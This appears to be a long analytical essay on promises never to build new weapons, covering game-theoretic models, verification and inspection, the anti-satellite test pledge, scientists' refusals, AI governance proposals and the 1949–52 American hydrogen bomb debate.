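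A British army memorandum from 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how officials can argue themselves into building. Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, a region near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they started. The memorandum left out the case in which neither country built, and concluded that Britain should build.

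Whether one side's restraint encourages the other's depends on what the rival wants. Jervis compares the Stag Hunt, in which both sides like mutual restraint best and arm only because they fear that the other will, with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side would most like to be the only one armed. In a Stag Hunt, a promise that the rival believes should be enough, because the rival then has no reason to arm. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, the same promise gives the rival a chance to be the only one armed. Mutual restraint is more likely if the game is repeated, since each side can answer the other's restraint with its own.

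Jervis thinks that the security dilemma comes mostly from the fear of being exploited, as a holder would be if it promised not to build and its rival then did. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does, rather than having to act at the first sign of danger. Such promises are therefore safer for large, well-protected states, which can better withstand a mistake.

A holder who thinks its weapon is provoking a rival needs some evidence that the rival is arming out of fear, because the security dilemma is not a general argument for trusting rivals. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a ruler with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security.

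### An illustrative model of the decision

A small model with invented figures can show how these considerations fit together. A holder decides whether to build a weapon, and what matters is who has it ten years later. If the holder builds, the rival's hazard rate of success is 1/3 a year, because the rival has seen that the weapon works and fears it. If the holder refrains, the rate is 1/10. The hazard-rate formula gives the rival a 96 per cent chance of success within ten years if the holder builds and a 63 per cent chance if it refrains.

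Let M be the cost to the holder if both sides have the weapon, V the value of being the only one to have it, and U the cost of facing it unmatched. Write p for the rival's chance of success if the holder builds, and q for its chance if the holder refrains. The expected results for the holder are

Build: −pM + (1 − p)V

Refrain: −qU

If nobody has the weapon, the result is zero. Refraining is therefore better when

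U < (pM − (1 − p)V) / q

Suppose M is 50 and V is 10. Building then has an expected result of about −48, nearly all of it from the likely outcome in which both sides are armed. Refraining is better if U is less than about 76. The holder should therefore refrain if facing the weapon without a matching one is no more than about one and a half times as bad as facing it with one.

The value of sole possession, V, hardly affects the threshold. If V were 100 instead of 10, the threshold would fall only to about 71, because a holder who builds has a 4 per cent chance of still being alone after ten years. The threshold depends far more on how much restraint slows the rival, as the table shows. The rival's rate if the holder builds stays at 1/3 throughout.

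| Rival's yearly rate if the holder refrains | Rival's chance within ten years | Refraining is better if U is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (no slower) | 96 per cent | 50 |
| 1/5 | 86 per cent | 55 |
| 1/10 | 63 per cent | 76 |
| 1/20 | 39 per cent | 122 |

If restraint does not slow the rival at all, it makes sense only when being the only side without the weapon is no worse than both sides having it. Even cutting the rival's annual chance of success from 1/3 to 1/5 does little to strengthen the case for restraint, because the rival will probably still succeed within ten years.

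A holder with another good deterrent might put U at 40, thinking that its other weapons would prevent an attack and that this one would only add risks of accident and theft. Refraining then has an expected result of about −25 if it cuts the rival's chance of success to 10 per cent, and −39 if it does not slow the rival. Both are better than building. A holder that expected to be conquered might put U at 200, and should refrain only if doing so would cut the rival's chance of success to below 24 per cent.

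The threshold also depends on the length of the period. It is about 98 over five years and 53 over thirty, since a rival with a rate of 1/10 will almost certainly succeed in thirty years. But the model makes restraint look worse than it is, because it ignores everything that happens before the end of the period. Over ten years, a holder who refrains would on average spend 6.3 years in a world without the weapon and 3.7 years facing it unmatched. A holder who builds would on average spend 2.9 years alone with it and 7.1 years facing an armed rival. If the holder counts the same harms and benefits year by year, refraining is better as long as facing the weapon unmatched is less than about 1.8 times as bad as both sides having it.

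People who agree about the probabilities can still disagree about U, and Jervis describes the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb in much this way. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters expected such a lead to be catastrophic.

### Keeping the means to rebuild

A holder can also hedge by giving up the weapon while keeping the means to make it quickly. The American writer Jonathan Schell proposed in *The Abolition* (1984) that all the nuclear powers do this, so that any country that broke the agreement would expect others to rearm. Christopher Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, calls this "weaponless deterrence". New Paradigms Forum's *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946, which would have distributed atomic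 plants among several countries for much the same reason.

Schell hoped experts would find a way for countries to rearm in about a month, according to a reader's letter in The New York Review of Books. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied that a country that had got rid of all its weapons could not rebuild so quickly. He also doubted that the nuclear powers would ever dismantle theirs. Zuckerman may have been too pessimistic about the speed, at least for a country that kept its nuclear material and staff ready. Schelling thought in 2009 that India might need a few weeks or less to rearm.

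With the model's figures, a hedge can be better than either building or full renunciation. Suppose the holder can match a successful rival within about a year, and the period of exposure adds 10 to the loss of 50 from mutual possession. If the rival sees the hedge as genuine restraint and keeps its rate at 1/10, the expected result is about −38, which is better than building. If the hedge alarms the rival enough to raise its rate to 1/5, the result is about −52, worse than building. A hedge therefore has to be ready enough to deter a rival without looking like a weapons programme.

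Schelling doubted that several countries could manage this at once. In a world without nuclear weapons, he expected the United States, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps a dozen others to have plans for rebuilding at short notice and for attacking each other's facilities. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, so inspectors would be very unlikely to find it all, and a responsible government would assume that others had hidden some. When war seemed likely, each government would hurry to rebuild. The first to succeed could destroy its enemies' facilities, or demand that they let its inspectors in.

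Schelling did see one way out, in which governments in a crisis might agree to rebuild small arsenals together, using the inspections they had set up for disarmament. But this would require a good deal of trust between rivals on the edge of war. Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, objected that Schelling overrated what a country could achieve by threatening others with a handful of weapons. The objection seems fair for a large country with hidden plants, but less so for a small one that could lose its capital to a single bomb.

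In his later essay *The Power of Abolition*, Schell accepted that only a return to nuclear arms could stop a great power from cheating, and that nobody could completely erase the ability to make them. But he wanted people to compare the dangers of a disarmed world with those of the world they had, in which more countries might get the bomb and terrorists might steal one. Schelling instead compared a disarmed world with a "nuclear quiet" among the established powers, and he wrote when further Russian and American reductions looked likely.

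Schelling and Schell also worried about different moments. Arsenals carry some risk of accident or theft every year, while the race to rebuild happens only in a crisis. Suppose, with invented figures, that existing arsenals carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year, and that a disarmed world has a severe crisis once every twenty years. The disarmed world is safer if fewer than one in five of those crises ends in disaster. Schelling would presumably have expected a higher proportion than Schell, and no one has experience of such a world that could settle the question.

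A sole holder that hedges is in a somewhat better position than Schelling's former nuclear powers, because it has built the weapon before and its rivals have not. It should usually win a race if both sides start at the same time. But a rival that had worked in secret and finished first would have a strong reason to attack the holder's laboratories before the holder could catch up. Ford's list of problems with weaponless deterrence includes the survival of such facilities and the difficulty of maintaining a programme that produces nothing for decades. He still thinks the ability to rebuild could let countries keep fewer weapons, even if they never gave up the last ones.

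### What rivals know about each other

The danger of a race also depends on what each side knows about the other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a weapon that could cause a disaster for both, such as a pathogen that escapes. Each state has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is k = x − s. The winner's weapon works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A state values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe success at 1 − η, where η measures enmity, or how much it minds losing.

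The chance that state 1 wins is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, the winner is a matter of luck. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 in performance gives a state about a 65 per cent chance of winning. If m is very large, even a tiny lead wins for certain. Decisiveness is likely to be low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the technology is a new version of an existing one.

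When both states know each other's capabilities and the race is extremely decisive, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead. Its safety level is its capability lead divided by enmity (η), up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows the leader to be completely safe, a lead of 0.45 leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 leaves a 90 per cent chance.

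Knowing a rival's capability can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a large gap have less reason to take risks, while states that discover they are close may cut corners to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which states know each other's capabilities with races in which each state knows only its own. In simulations with high enmity, open information was safer when m was below about 6, and secrecy was safer when m was higher. More enmity made every version of the race more dangerous. Letting the loser run risky tests of its own did too, because each state then benefited less from its own caution.

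The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the model. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1959, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief with boasts. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, compared with its own 40. Accurate information would have given the Americans less reason to hurry. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 had the opposite effect, because it showed two closely matched states that they were in a race. These examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they do not test it.

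A large lead may not be reassuring when the rivals are bitter enemies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind usually waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, if the two states are only moderately hostile. When they are very hostile, a wider gap in the model increases the danger.

The race to rebuild that Schelling feared has several of the features that make open information dangerous in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. The former nuclear powers would already know which designs work, so the race would probably be decisive. Years of inspections would have shown them roughly how capable their rivals were, and a country on the brink of war would badly want to avoid losing. If the inspections showed that the rivals were closely matched, they could therefore encourage governments to cut corners in a crisis, even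 though they make a promise easier to believe in peacetime.

In the model, both states are racing, so it cannot be used to decide whether a holder should stay out. It can help a holder that stops decide what to reveal. A wide lead may persuade a moderately hostile rival that trying to catch up is pointless. But the lead shrinks if the holder stops work and the rival continues, and if the holder keeps publishing how far it has got, the rival will eventually see that it could win.

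## What makes a promise never to build believable

A promise is hard to believe when its maker may later gain by breaking it, which is known as the commitment problem. A country that feels safe may destroy its only example of a terrible weapon and sincerely promise never to build another. But if a neighbour moved an army to the border ten years later, the weapon would be very useful. The neighbour can foresee this, so it has reason to doubt even a sincere promise from the start.

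In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that the problem can arise even between governments that understand each other perfectly. He compared them to two gunslingers who would each most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it.

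Words alone do little to make a promise believable. In Fearon's model, a government that loses nothing by making an announcement will say whatever serves it best, so the other side learns nothing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect.

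Suppose, with invented figures, that a country would lose 20 in trade and reputation if it broke its promise never to rebuild a weapon. It keeps the promise in peacetime, when the weapon is worth only 5 to it, but rebuilds in a crisis, when the weapon is worth 100. Other countries can prevent this by raising the penalty above 100, or by protecting the country so well that the weapon is worth less than 20 to it even in a crisis. The promise also holds if rebuilding takes longer than the crisis lasts.

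### What strengthens a promise

A government that has destroyed its special plant and needs four years to rebuild it gains little by breaking its promise in a crisis that will be over in six months. But because rebuilding takes so long, it may start earlier, when it only suspects a danger.

Inspection gives other countries time to react, as long as the inspected government keeps letting inspectors in. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty limiting Russian and American nuclear weapons, a year after invading Ukraine. Expelling inspectors still warns other countries that something may have changed.

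Penalties deter only if the promiser expects to suffer them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran addressed Baruch's old worry about the Security Council veto. If a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could help restore them but not block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025.

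A promise is also easier to believe if keeping it serves the promiser's interests. Rivals could see for themselves why a dominant navy would not want Fulton's mines, though their confidence should fall if the navy started to lose its lead.

### Promises with and without conditions

An unconditional promise is simple and leaves no conditions to argue about. But it gives rivals no extra reason for restraint, since the promiser will refrain whatever they do. It is also harder to believe, because it still applies when the promiser would most want to be free of it.

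A country can instead promise not to build the weapon as long as nobody else does. Rivals then know that if they build it, that country probably will too. Many countries that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, similarly reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

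Conditional promises can collapse by mistake. If one side has a 3 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has started building, the chance of at least one such mistake in twenty years is about 46 per cent. A government that wants to escape its promise can also claim to have seen a violation. Conditional promises therefore depend even more than unconditional ones on good information about rivals.

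### Not to use, test, possess or research

A promise that forbids more leaves the promiser further from having the weapon, but it is generally harder to check.

| Promise not to | What others may notice if it is broken | What the promiser can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weapon | The attack | Build, test and store it |
| Test it | An explosion or debris, if the test is large | Design it, and build it untested |
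| Possess it | Little, unless inspectors or spies find it | Keep the knowledge and some of the plants |
| Research it | Perhaps nothing | Keep what it already knows |

The Nth Country physicists expected that a newcomer could not trust an untested hydrogen bomb. If they were right, a newcomer that promised not to test would come close to giving up the weapon. The same promise would restrict a former holder much less, because it could go back to a design it had already tested.

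### Inspection against secrecy

A country whose rivals fear secret cheating could in principle let them look wherever they like. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom do this because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating also see things that would help their own country attack.

Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches it. Let *a* be the chance that secret work succeeds in a given period, and *d* the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is what the first state would gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught, and *c* is the cost of the work. Ignoring the discount on future benefits, an agreement can prevent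 cheating if

[a + d(1 − a)]S ≥ aG − c

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, since it forfeits the reward if it is caught or if it succeeds and the other side sees the weapon. The right side is its expected gain. If *a* is 0.1, *G* is 50, *c* is 1 and *S* is 10, the watching state needs at least a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating in each period. If the agreement is worth twice as much, so that *S* is 20, a one-in-nine chance is enough.

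The agreement also has to be safe for the inspected state. If inspections thorough enough to detect a third of violations also reveal which buildings to bomb, the inspecting side may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. In that case, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

Between the world wars, France wanted thorough inspections to be sure Germany remained weaker. Britain resisted them because they would have exposed gaps in its own forces. The great powers did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. Coe and Vaynman found the same pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons each side could monitor from outside. Iraq's leaders feared the United States would use inspections to help overthrow them, and Iraq never convinced the world that it had disarmed.

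A government that plans to cheat can give the same excuse, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference. In 1946 the Soviet Union had good reason to fear foreign inspectors, but it was also building a bomb.

### Checking a warhead without seeing inside it

Inspectors who come to count weapons can also learn how to make them. Suppose two nuclear powers agree to dismantle some warheads, and one presents them in sealed containers. The inspectors want to know that the warheads are real, because a country could hand over dummies and keep the originals. But opening the containers would reveal the design. In *Secrecy, verification, and purposeful ignorance*, the historian Wellerstein (2016) also points out that an enemy who knew the exact contents might learn how to disable the warhead with radiation.

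Groups at Princeton and MIT have worked on a solution borrowed from cryptography, the zero-knowledge proof, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Wellerstein illustrates the idea with a picture puzzle in which players look for a small figure in a crowd. A player who has found him can cover the page with a large sheet of paper that has a hole just big enough to show him. The other player sees the figure but learns nothing about where he is on the page. In this version, the first player could easily cheat by holding a different picture behind the hole.

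Inspectors can check a warhead by sending neutrons through its container and counting how many reach each of several detectors. A real warhead produces a characteristic pattern of counts, which is secret. If the pattern is 30, 70 and 50 on three detectors, the owner secretly loads them with counts of 70, 30 and 50 before the inspection. After the measurement, every detector reads about 100, so the inspectors learn that the object matches without learning the pattern. A dummy that added 40 to each detector would give 110, 70 and 90.

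The owner could cheat by loading the detectors so that a dummy passes. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which to use on the container and which to use on a warhead they already trust, such as one taken from a missile in service. A cheating owner has an even chance of being caught in each round. After ten independent rounds, the chance of escaping detection is about one in a thousand.

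This method eases the conflict only for objects that the owner presents. It cannot find a warhead hidden in another building or show that nobody is designing a new one, so verifying a promise never to rebuild would still depend on searches and spies.

### When the weapon looks like a civilian product

Governments seldom want to ban a technology altogether, because they also use it for peaceful purposes. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that if the military version looks like the civilian one, a country can cheat by passing it off as civilian, and others need closer inspection to detect this. If the technology is also widely used throughout the armed forces and the economy, they add, closer inspection exposes many other secrets.

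They examined 24 technologies, some of which changed enough over time to count as more than one case. The table gives examples.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian versions | Long-range missiles after 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or limited inspection |
| Hard to tell from civilian versions | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons and recent drones: no agreements |

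Long-range missiles show how a technology can become easier to control. When the United States proposed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and space flights. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and quite different. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

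Peaceful nuclear plants are as hard to tell from military ones as the consultants of 1946 feared. But inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so many governments have accepted inspectors. In 1967, West German officials worried about industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections could reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of many uses and close resemblance a "dead zone". Agreements are lacking there, with the main exception of the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections and which the Soviet Union secretly broke. Their evidence is less clear than the table suggests, because they had to judge each technology themselves and governments may never have wanted to limit some of the technologies. For example, they count the absence of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong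 support for their theory. But their argument explains why an inventor's device would be easier to renounce if it had no peaceful use.

### The anti-satellite pledge

Satellites moved into the dead zone during the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

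In April 2022 the United States made a much narrower promise, on its own and without conditions. Vice President Kamala Harris announced that it would no longer conduct destructive tests of missiles fired from Earth at satellites. Five months earlier, Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. Several governments and companies watch objects in orbit, so a country could hardly break this promise in secret.

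Canada made the same pledge within weeks, followed by New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and others. By the end of 2023, 37 countries had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to make it, by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

Four countries have destroyed their own satellites with missiles: the United States, Russia, China and India. Of these, only the United States has pledged not to do so in tests, so nearly all the countries that made the pledge gave up something they had never done. The United States did not give up much either. It had last shot down a satellite in 2008, and it can still keep such missiles, test them without hitting anything and use them in a war. The promise is believable partly because it requires countries to give up so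 little. It may still discourage tests by making them more embarrassing, and fewer tests would mean less debris endangering everyone's satellites.

### Scientists who refuse

In January 1947 *The Atlantic Monthly* published a letter from Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, to a researcher at an aircraft company who had asked for one of his wartime papers to use in work on guided missiles. Wiener refused to send it and said he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists.

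Wiener knew that the refusal would not stop the missile work. He acknowledged in the letter that the researcher could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so his protest over past work was mostly a formality. In his book *Cybernetics* the following year, he wrote that scientists could not suppress the new technology, and that trying to would only leave it to the most irresponsible and venal engineers.

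The usual objection to individual refusals is that somebody else takes the refuser's place and may have fewer scruples. This objection is stronger when more people could do the work. If ten people could, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse is under 3 per cent. If only two could, it is 49 per cent. A refusal may also slow a project that finds a less able replacement, or persuade other people to refuse. Wiener's promise about future work was probably more useful than his refusal to send the old paper, because nobody else could supply work he had not yet written.

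Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, appealed in 1995 to scientists in all countries to stop working on nuclear weapons. In April 1997 he wrote to President Clinton, asking that the United States declare that it was not developing new weapons of mass destruction. He wanted the government to stop paying for experiments, computer calculations and even creative thought aimed at new kinds of nuclear weapon. A government that withdraws funding can stop a whole programme, even if some of its scientists would have kept working.

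Other countries could not have checked a promise to stop thinking up new kinds of weapon, but Bethe's case did not depend on their believing it. He thought American laboratories were by far the most likely to invent such a weapon, that any such invention would eventually spread and threaten the United States, and that the country already had all the designs it needed. He also recalled that the big secret of the atomic bomb had been that it could be done. If he was right, the United States would have gained by stopping even if no other country made a similar promise. The argument is weaker if a rival is close to the same invention, because American restraint would then delay the invention less.

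### Reassuring rivals about powerful AI

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a harder promise, in which a country keeps building a technology but promises to limit how it uses it. They suppose that the United States might develop AI powerful enough to overwhelm its rivals, and that those rivals might attack first to prevent this. They ask how the United States could convince them that it would never use such an advantage to threaten their survival.

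In their model, a state can't make its promise believable by spending money to show good intentions. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 from dominating its rival and lose 30 in a preventive war. If it can avoid the war by spending 10 on a gesture of goodwill, it will spend the 10, dominate its rival and gain 90 overall. A peaceful state would spend the 10 too, so the rival can't tell which kind of state it faces. A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise can make the promise believable, but it has to be at least as large as the gain from breaking it.

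Such a penalty is hard to arrange for a state that may soon be much richer and stronger than everyone else. Foreign disapproval might no longer matter to it, and its voters might not mind a broken promise to an enemy. Its intentions could also change if new leaders take over or the old ones come to like having so much power. Companies have a similar problem. In 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause AI development if its safeguards were inadequate.

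Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets if it strikes first. They admit that governments are very unlikely to accept such measures today. An aggressive state might also recover the chips by force, or make a weapon register an attack that had not happened.

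Rivals may be easier to reassure when they are uncertain. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 20 per cent chance of being overwhelmed. It thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an overwhelming advantage is possible, an 80 per cent chance that the United States will get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it. Multiplied together, these give a 32 per cent chance of being overwhelmed. If diplomacy and new legal limits on the president's war powers reduce the last figure to 30 per cent, the total falls to about 19 per cent and the rival does not attack. A rival that was certain of the first two points would be much harder to reassure.

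### Checking a ban on AI research

A country could instead promise not to develop more powerful AI at all. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support an international ban on such research. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a draft agreement to halt the development of AI that surpasses humans. He leaves open exactly which research the agreement should forbid.

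Governments could use some familiar methods, such as rewarding whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families, interviewing researchers, and stationing auditors in AI companies. An American programme for reporting financial crimes, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Other methods would need new technology, such as software that examines a company's code and reports only violations, so that inspectors never see the company's trade secrets.

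Large computing centres are the easiest part to watch. If inspectors reviewed the training of every large AI model, a secret group could not use the biggest centres to apply a forbidden discovery. But making the discovery may take very little equipment. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that about half of the new methods behind two AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight advanced AI chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

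Scher therefore regards secret data centres as the hardest problem. Inspectors could ask to search a suspicious building, but a right to search is useful only if governments are willing to use it. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none ever has.

For now, governments could notice if experts disappeared into a secret project, because so few people matter to the most advanced research (tens of thousands, by Scher's rough estimate). AI systems may soon do much of this research. A secret project would then need chips but few people, so there would be hardly anyone to interview or to report it.

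## The hydrogen bomb: a pledge proposed and refused, 1949 to 1952

In September 1949 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Some American scientists and politicians wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, then often called the Super, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Physicists had studied the theory for seven years, at low priority, without finding a workable design. No country had the weapon, so the United States could still promise not to be the first to build it.

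The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists what to do. Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as chairman. All eight advised against an all-out effort to build the bomb.

### The advisers' reasons

The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted more nuclear material, more atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, and further work on boosters, which are fission bombs that use a little fusion to increase their power. Its members also thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. York (1975), a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, cites this estimate in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* against the charge that Oppenheimer had deliberately understated the chances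 of success.

The members also agreed that nobody could be confident in a design without testing it, and that the power of a working design would be limited only by what a ship or aircraft could carry. They asked the government to release enough information to explain its decision to the public.

Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional promise never to build the weapon. They wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide, and that the world would be much better off if nobody demonstrated that it worked. They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would have one within ten years. They argued that American work on the bomb would not deter Soviet work, and that if the Soviet Union used a hydrogen bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in reply. They also thought the United States could set an example of limits on total war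 by not building the weapon.

The claim about reprisals rests partly on how the area a bomb destroys grows with its energy. The area grows roughly as the energy to the power of two-thirds, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area, which matches the figures the six gave. A hundred ordinary atomic bombs would destroy the same area with a tenth of the total energy, but they would need many more aircraft, and enough of those would have to get past the defences.

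The other two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say that starting the programme would be wrong, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop such weapons. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect another country's work once it led to a test, and that American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

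According to the committee's main report, some members wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. Fermi and Rabi's annex is less clear on this, because they also condemned the programme on ethical grounds that would apply whatever the Soviet Union did.

### The case for building

The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission were divided. In November their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent President Truman a joint memorandum with several individual statements (Lilienthal 1949, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*). Lilienthal and two others recommended against building the weapon "at this time", a weaker position than the advisers' "never". Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about controlling all weapons of mass destruction. If that failed or looked too slow, they would build the bomb, provided the Defense Department agreed, and announce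 it publicly.

Dean argued that a public renunciation could give the Soviet Union a monopoly on the weapon. He expected it to worry Americans, weaken the confidence of allies in Western Europe and have no good effect on the Soviet government. He also thought it was a mistake to give up the weapon before anyone had properly studied its military value. Soviet leaders might put off a war, he argued, if they knew that one American bomb could destroy Moscow, and if war did come, the weapon might decide the outcome.

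Other supporters put the case more strongly. They included the physicist Edward Teller, who had promoted the hydrogen bomb for years, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. In York's summary, they argued that the Soviet Union would succeed sooner or later, so restraint would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. They saw no moral difference between this weapon and any other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not.

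The two sides disagreed mainly about how bad it would be to face a Soviet hydrogen bomb with only atomic bombs (U in the decision model above). All five commissioners accepted that Soviet scientists knew the basic ideas and could probably build the bomb about as quickly as American scientists. They also agreed that the United States would probably detect the first Soviet test, and that by 1956 hydrogen bombs might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy. Neither Dean nor the six advisers expected the American decision to stop Soviet work directly.

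Henry Smyth, the author of the Smyth Report and now one of the commissioners, added that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to build at full speed. He wanted an early review if talks failed, but he didn't want to name in advance the Soviet actions that would change American policy, because the threat of a hydrogen bomb would then hang over any negotiations.

A public promise would also have revealed little. The commissioners thought the general principles were so well known that discussing them would expose no secrets, and that the government could hardly hide its decision.

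### Truman's decision

On 31 January 1950 Truman directed the Commission to continue work on all forms of weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. A civil defence official later quoted his wording in *Statement by Acting FCDA Administrator J. J. Wadsworth*. Truman did not first try the secret approach to the Soviet Union that even Dean and Strauss had suggested.

By then the debate had leaked. Wellerstein and Geist (2017) write in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the publicity prompted Truman to act. The spy Klaus Fuchs had signed a confession four days before Truman's order, and British officials announced it shortly after the order. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, are unsure whether the confession affected that order, but they think it clearly influenced a second one six weeks later, in which Truman approved an all-out programme.

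The government had committed itself to a weapon that nobody knew how to make. Within months, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that the leading design would probably not work. Hans Bethe later said they could have done these calculations earlier, because the data already existed. Early in 1951, Ulam and Teller found a different approach that worked.

If the calculations had come first, the 1949 argument might have gone differently. A promise not to build the bomb would have seemed to give up less, since the only design under serious study was failing. But some people would also have seen less need for a promise.

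### The proposal to postpone the first test

In April 1952 the State Department set up a panel on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired it, and the other members were Vannevar Bush, Allen Dulles of the Central Intelligence Agency, the president of Dartmouth College and the head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The first full test of a hydrogen bomb was scheduled for November at the Pacific atoll of Eniwetok.

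According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Bush suggested on 6 May that the United States agree not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union gave the same assurance. Neither country would have to admit inspectors, and the Americans would find out whether the Soviet government kept its word.

This proposal asked for less than the 1949 pledge. Both countries could have continued their research, but neither could have proved that a design worked. Two years later Bush said it was the only kind of agreement he had thought possible with the Soviet Union, because a violation would have been immediately obvious. The United States would also have been well placed to respond, since it had a device almost ready to test.

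Bush had a second reason to delay. He had headed the panel that reviewed debris from the first Soviet atomic test, which American scientists had used to work out the type of bomb and something about how it was made. He expected Soviet scientists to learn from an American test in the same way. Oppenheimer said the State Department's panel had also expected them to learn a lot from it.

The panel recommended postponement, but the government went ahead. American soldiers were fighting in Korea, and State Department officials doubted that any disarmament plan could take effect before a truce. Everyone at the May meeting agreed that the United States above all did not want to stop rearming alone. Bush had proposed a mutual promise, but an American postponement while the Soviet Union considered its answer would have looked rather like stopping alone.

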